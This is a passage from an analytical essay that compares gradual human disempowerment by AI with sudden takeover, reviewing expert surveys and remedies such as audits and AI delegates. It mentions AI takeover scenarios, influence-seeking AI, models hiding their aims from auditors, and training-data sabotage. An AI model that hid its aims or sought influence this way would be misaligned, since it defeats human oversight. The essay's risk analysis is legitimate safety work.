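Both accounts include some of this feedback, so the charge that they leave it out altogether is too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and mentions that citizens resist surveillance, though in her account the government responds with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution and expect AI-enhanced police to make both less effective. But Jedlička is right that neither account works out how strong the resistance might be or when it would succeed.

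Jedlička points to resistance that has already happened. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Campaigners held hunger strikes in 2025, and in 2026 opponents of AI tried to sabotage models by adding bad data to their training material. Jedlička acknowledges that the protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, but he expects them to grow if people lose jobs or freedoms. Skilled professionals may also be better able to organize than earlier workers who lost their jobs to machines.

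Governments can also intervene abruptly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was an export control rather than a response to protest, but it counts against any scenario in which AI spreads without interruption. Progress continued despite the order and the protests, and Anthropic released the stronger Fable 5.2 in November.

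Jedlička expects the anticipation of powerful AI to matter as much as its effects. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological one. If enough people believe that AI is about to take away their power, they may prevent the loss, making the prediction self-defeating. Fear of a gradual loss is at least spreading beyond specialists. In October, CBS News presented the warning to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

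Jedlička's historical examples give less reason for hope. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect, and the government sent soldiers against them. He accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen whoever is in power. His criticism is most convincing for the early years, when companies still need workers and governments still need soldiers. If people waited until AI had replaced both, they could be just as angry but have much less effect.

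He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. People could then see the damage in some countries before it reached everyone. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that hold back will fall behind, so the strongest economies may be those where people have lost the most influence.

### Whether people can wait

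Davidson argues that work on gradual disempowerment can mostly wait. By the time a takeover by AI or by a small group looked likely, it might be too late to respond, and the plotters would fight any attempt to stop them. Gradual disempowerment would unfold more slowly, so people would understand it better as it happened, and they could ask powerful AI for help unless it was badly misaligned. They would also have a very strong reason to act if everyone stood to lose everything.

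Kulveit and colleagues think people might notice the problem and still fail to coordinate, because companies that profit from replacing people with AI would use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. By the time most people understood the problem, they might have lost much of their ability to solve it. There might also never be a single moment when the need to act became obvious.

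Both sides can be right about what changes over time. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, people become more likely to know what to do but less likely to still have the power to do it. The last column multiplies the two probabilities.

| Year | Know what to do | Still have the power | Succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 10 | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| 20 | 80% | 40% | 32% |
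| 30 | 90% | 10% | 9% |

A ten-year wait more than doubles the chance of success, as Davidson would expect, but a thirty-year wait halves it. If the same changes took three years instead of thirty, the best moment would come after one year, when many governments would still be drafting a law.

In an online debate about gradual disempowerment, one participant compared it to climate change. Scientists have described the danger in detail for decades, yet governments still haven't done enough. Another participant thought the comparison too gloomy, because the official scientific reports are less alarming than people suppose. Either way, climate change shows that a slow, well-understood problem isn't solved automatically, and that industries that profit from it have time to organize.

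Davidson's argument is a good reason to delay expensive restrictions whose effects nobody can predict yet. Measurement shouldn't wait, though, because nobody can go back in twenty years and record how officials made decisions in 2026. Efforts to preserve essential skills can't wait either, because people who have them, such as grid engineers, will retire in the meantime.

### How experts weigh the routes

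By 2021, specialists were no longer thinking mainly about a sudden takeover. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". One scenario was the takeover associated with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and two came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

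The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, while "other" received 20 percent. Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. About 77 percent of them gave at least one scenario 5 percent or less, yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. Most also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

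Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario since entering the field. According to the survey, this may only mean that they now expected some other disaster first. The survey is also old, and was done before Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment in its present form.

A February 2026 survey covered 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. They gave a single estimate for both outcomes and weren't asked how either would come about. 73 percent wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from seizing power with AI, while opinion leaned slightly towards less effort on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. These answers were about where extra work would help, so they don't show which danger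 respondents thought was more likely.

One critic objected that the organizers had invited people with similar views and given them essays arguing for this priority before polling them. The organizers replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays. Either way, the selection is a serious limitation, since people who think the risk is small rarely attend such events. In the 25 interviews about automated AI research, which included academics and company researchers, the most common worries were again concentrated power and rapid progress out of public view.

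Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11 percent for malicious use, 9 percent for misinformation and 7 percent for jobs. On Kasirzadeh's view, some of those more immediate harms could be early parts of an existential risk, but the respondents may not have seen them that way.

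In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts. If AI progress is rapid until 2030, the median expert sees a 10 percent chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. If progress is slow, the estimate is 2 percent. Neither estimate covers a future in which people stay healthy but powerless. With rapid progress, the median expert also sees about a one in four chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040, which either route could cause.

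Individual estimates differ even more. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50 percent chance, mostly between 2030 and 2040, that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. Davidson, assuming that researchers have solved alignment, guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration. Critch's estimate, as quoted, doesn't include that assumption. Even allowing for this difference, the estimates are too far apart to support a firm ranking of the two routes.

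### Matching remedies to the routes

Kasirzadeh argues that the two kinds of risk need different institutions. For a decisive catastrophe, she proposes international monitoring of advanced AI and emergency plans, much like the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulating harms, she proposes many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. But most financial regulators failed to foresee the 2008 crisis, even though they had far better data than anyone has about human influence.

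| Remedy | Mainly addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring human influence | Gradual loss | Some measures exist, but nobody knows what level is dangerous |
| Keeping people in important decisions | Gradual loss, and coups that need obedient staff | Human soldiers and officials have refused orders, but competition rewards removing them |
| Spreading ownership | Loss of income, and rule by a few | Governments can redistribute wealth, but none has done so after wages collapsed |
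| AI that represents individuals | Gradual loss | Mostly proposals |
| Limiting the pace of development | Both routes | Governments have restricted access to models, but not held progress back for long |
| Auditing developers | Decisive advantage and influence-seeking AI | Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in a company's safety case |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how complicated laws have become as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. Sharma and colleagues have shown that researchers can look for disempowerment in individual conversations, but a country also needs measures of its institutions. Measurement alone doesn't change anything, and companies that had to meet targets could improve their figures without giving people more control. For example, official figures might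 count 500 AI decisions as human decisions because a manager approved them all in an eight-hour day, with less than a minute for each.

Laws that require human oversight have the same weakness. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value such rules sacrifice, the harder companies will try to get around them. If a rule lowers a country's growth from 10 to 9 percent a year, its economy will be about 24 percent smaller after 30 years than it would have been. If growth falls to 5 percent, the economy will be 75 percent smaller. A country might accept the first loss to keep governing itself, but the second could leave it too weak to resist its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. It makes sense to keep people in decisions where delay does little harm and their refusal matters most, such as whether to use force against citizens.

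Spreading ownership would help people who could no longer earn a living, and it would make rule by a few less likely. It would do little against an AI system that could take their property. Redistribution is also politically difficult. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a universal basic income fails because companies resist the taxes needed to fund it. That is a reason to introduce the taxes before companies are powerful enough to block them, though voters may see little need for them while most people still have jobs.

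Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates to represent people in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow. Davidson thinks such delegates could fix many problems of political oversight. The delegates would have to be truthful and loyal, so this remedy depends on alignment more than any other here. They could also make a takeover easier. If most citizens' delegates were copies of one company's model, a hidden change to that model could sway millions of votes. Using delegates from several independent developers would reduce this risk.

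Slower development would give people more time on either route. Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed about the size of the risk but agreed that faster progress leaves less time for laws and society to adapt. They saw much lower risk in a slow-progress world, but that doesn't prove a deliberate slowdown would work, because enforcing one brings its own dangers. The median expert sees a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But blocking a public release doesn't stop a company from using the system internally, which is where a decisive advantage would most likely begin.

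Audits could examine how AI companies work internally. In September 2026, AI developers signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, known as the White House accord. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so it is too early to judge how well the arrangement works. METR's reviews of Anthropic are an encouraging precedent, because outside reviewers found weaknesses that the public version of the company's report didn't reveal.

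Auditors would need access to unreleased models and to records of who can give those models orders. Otherwise they could miss a model that hides its aims or an executive who plans to misuse a model. Even a perfect audit of every developer would reveal little about whether parliaments, courts and workers were losing influence, because most of that loss would happen among the developers' customers.
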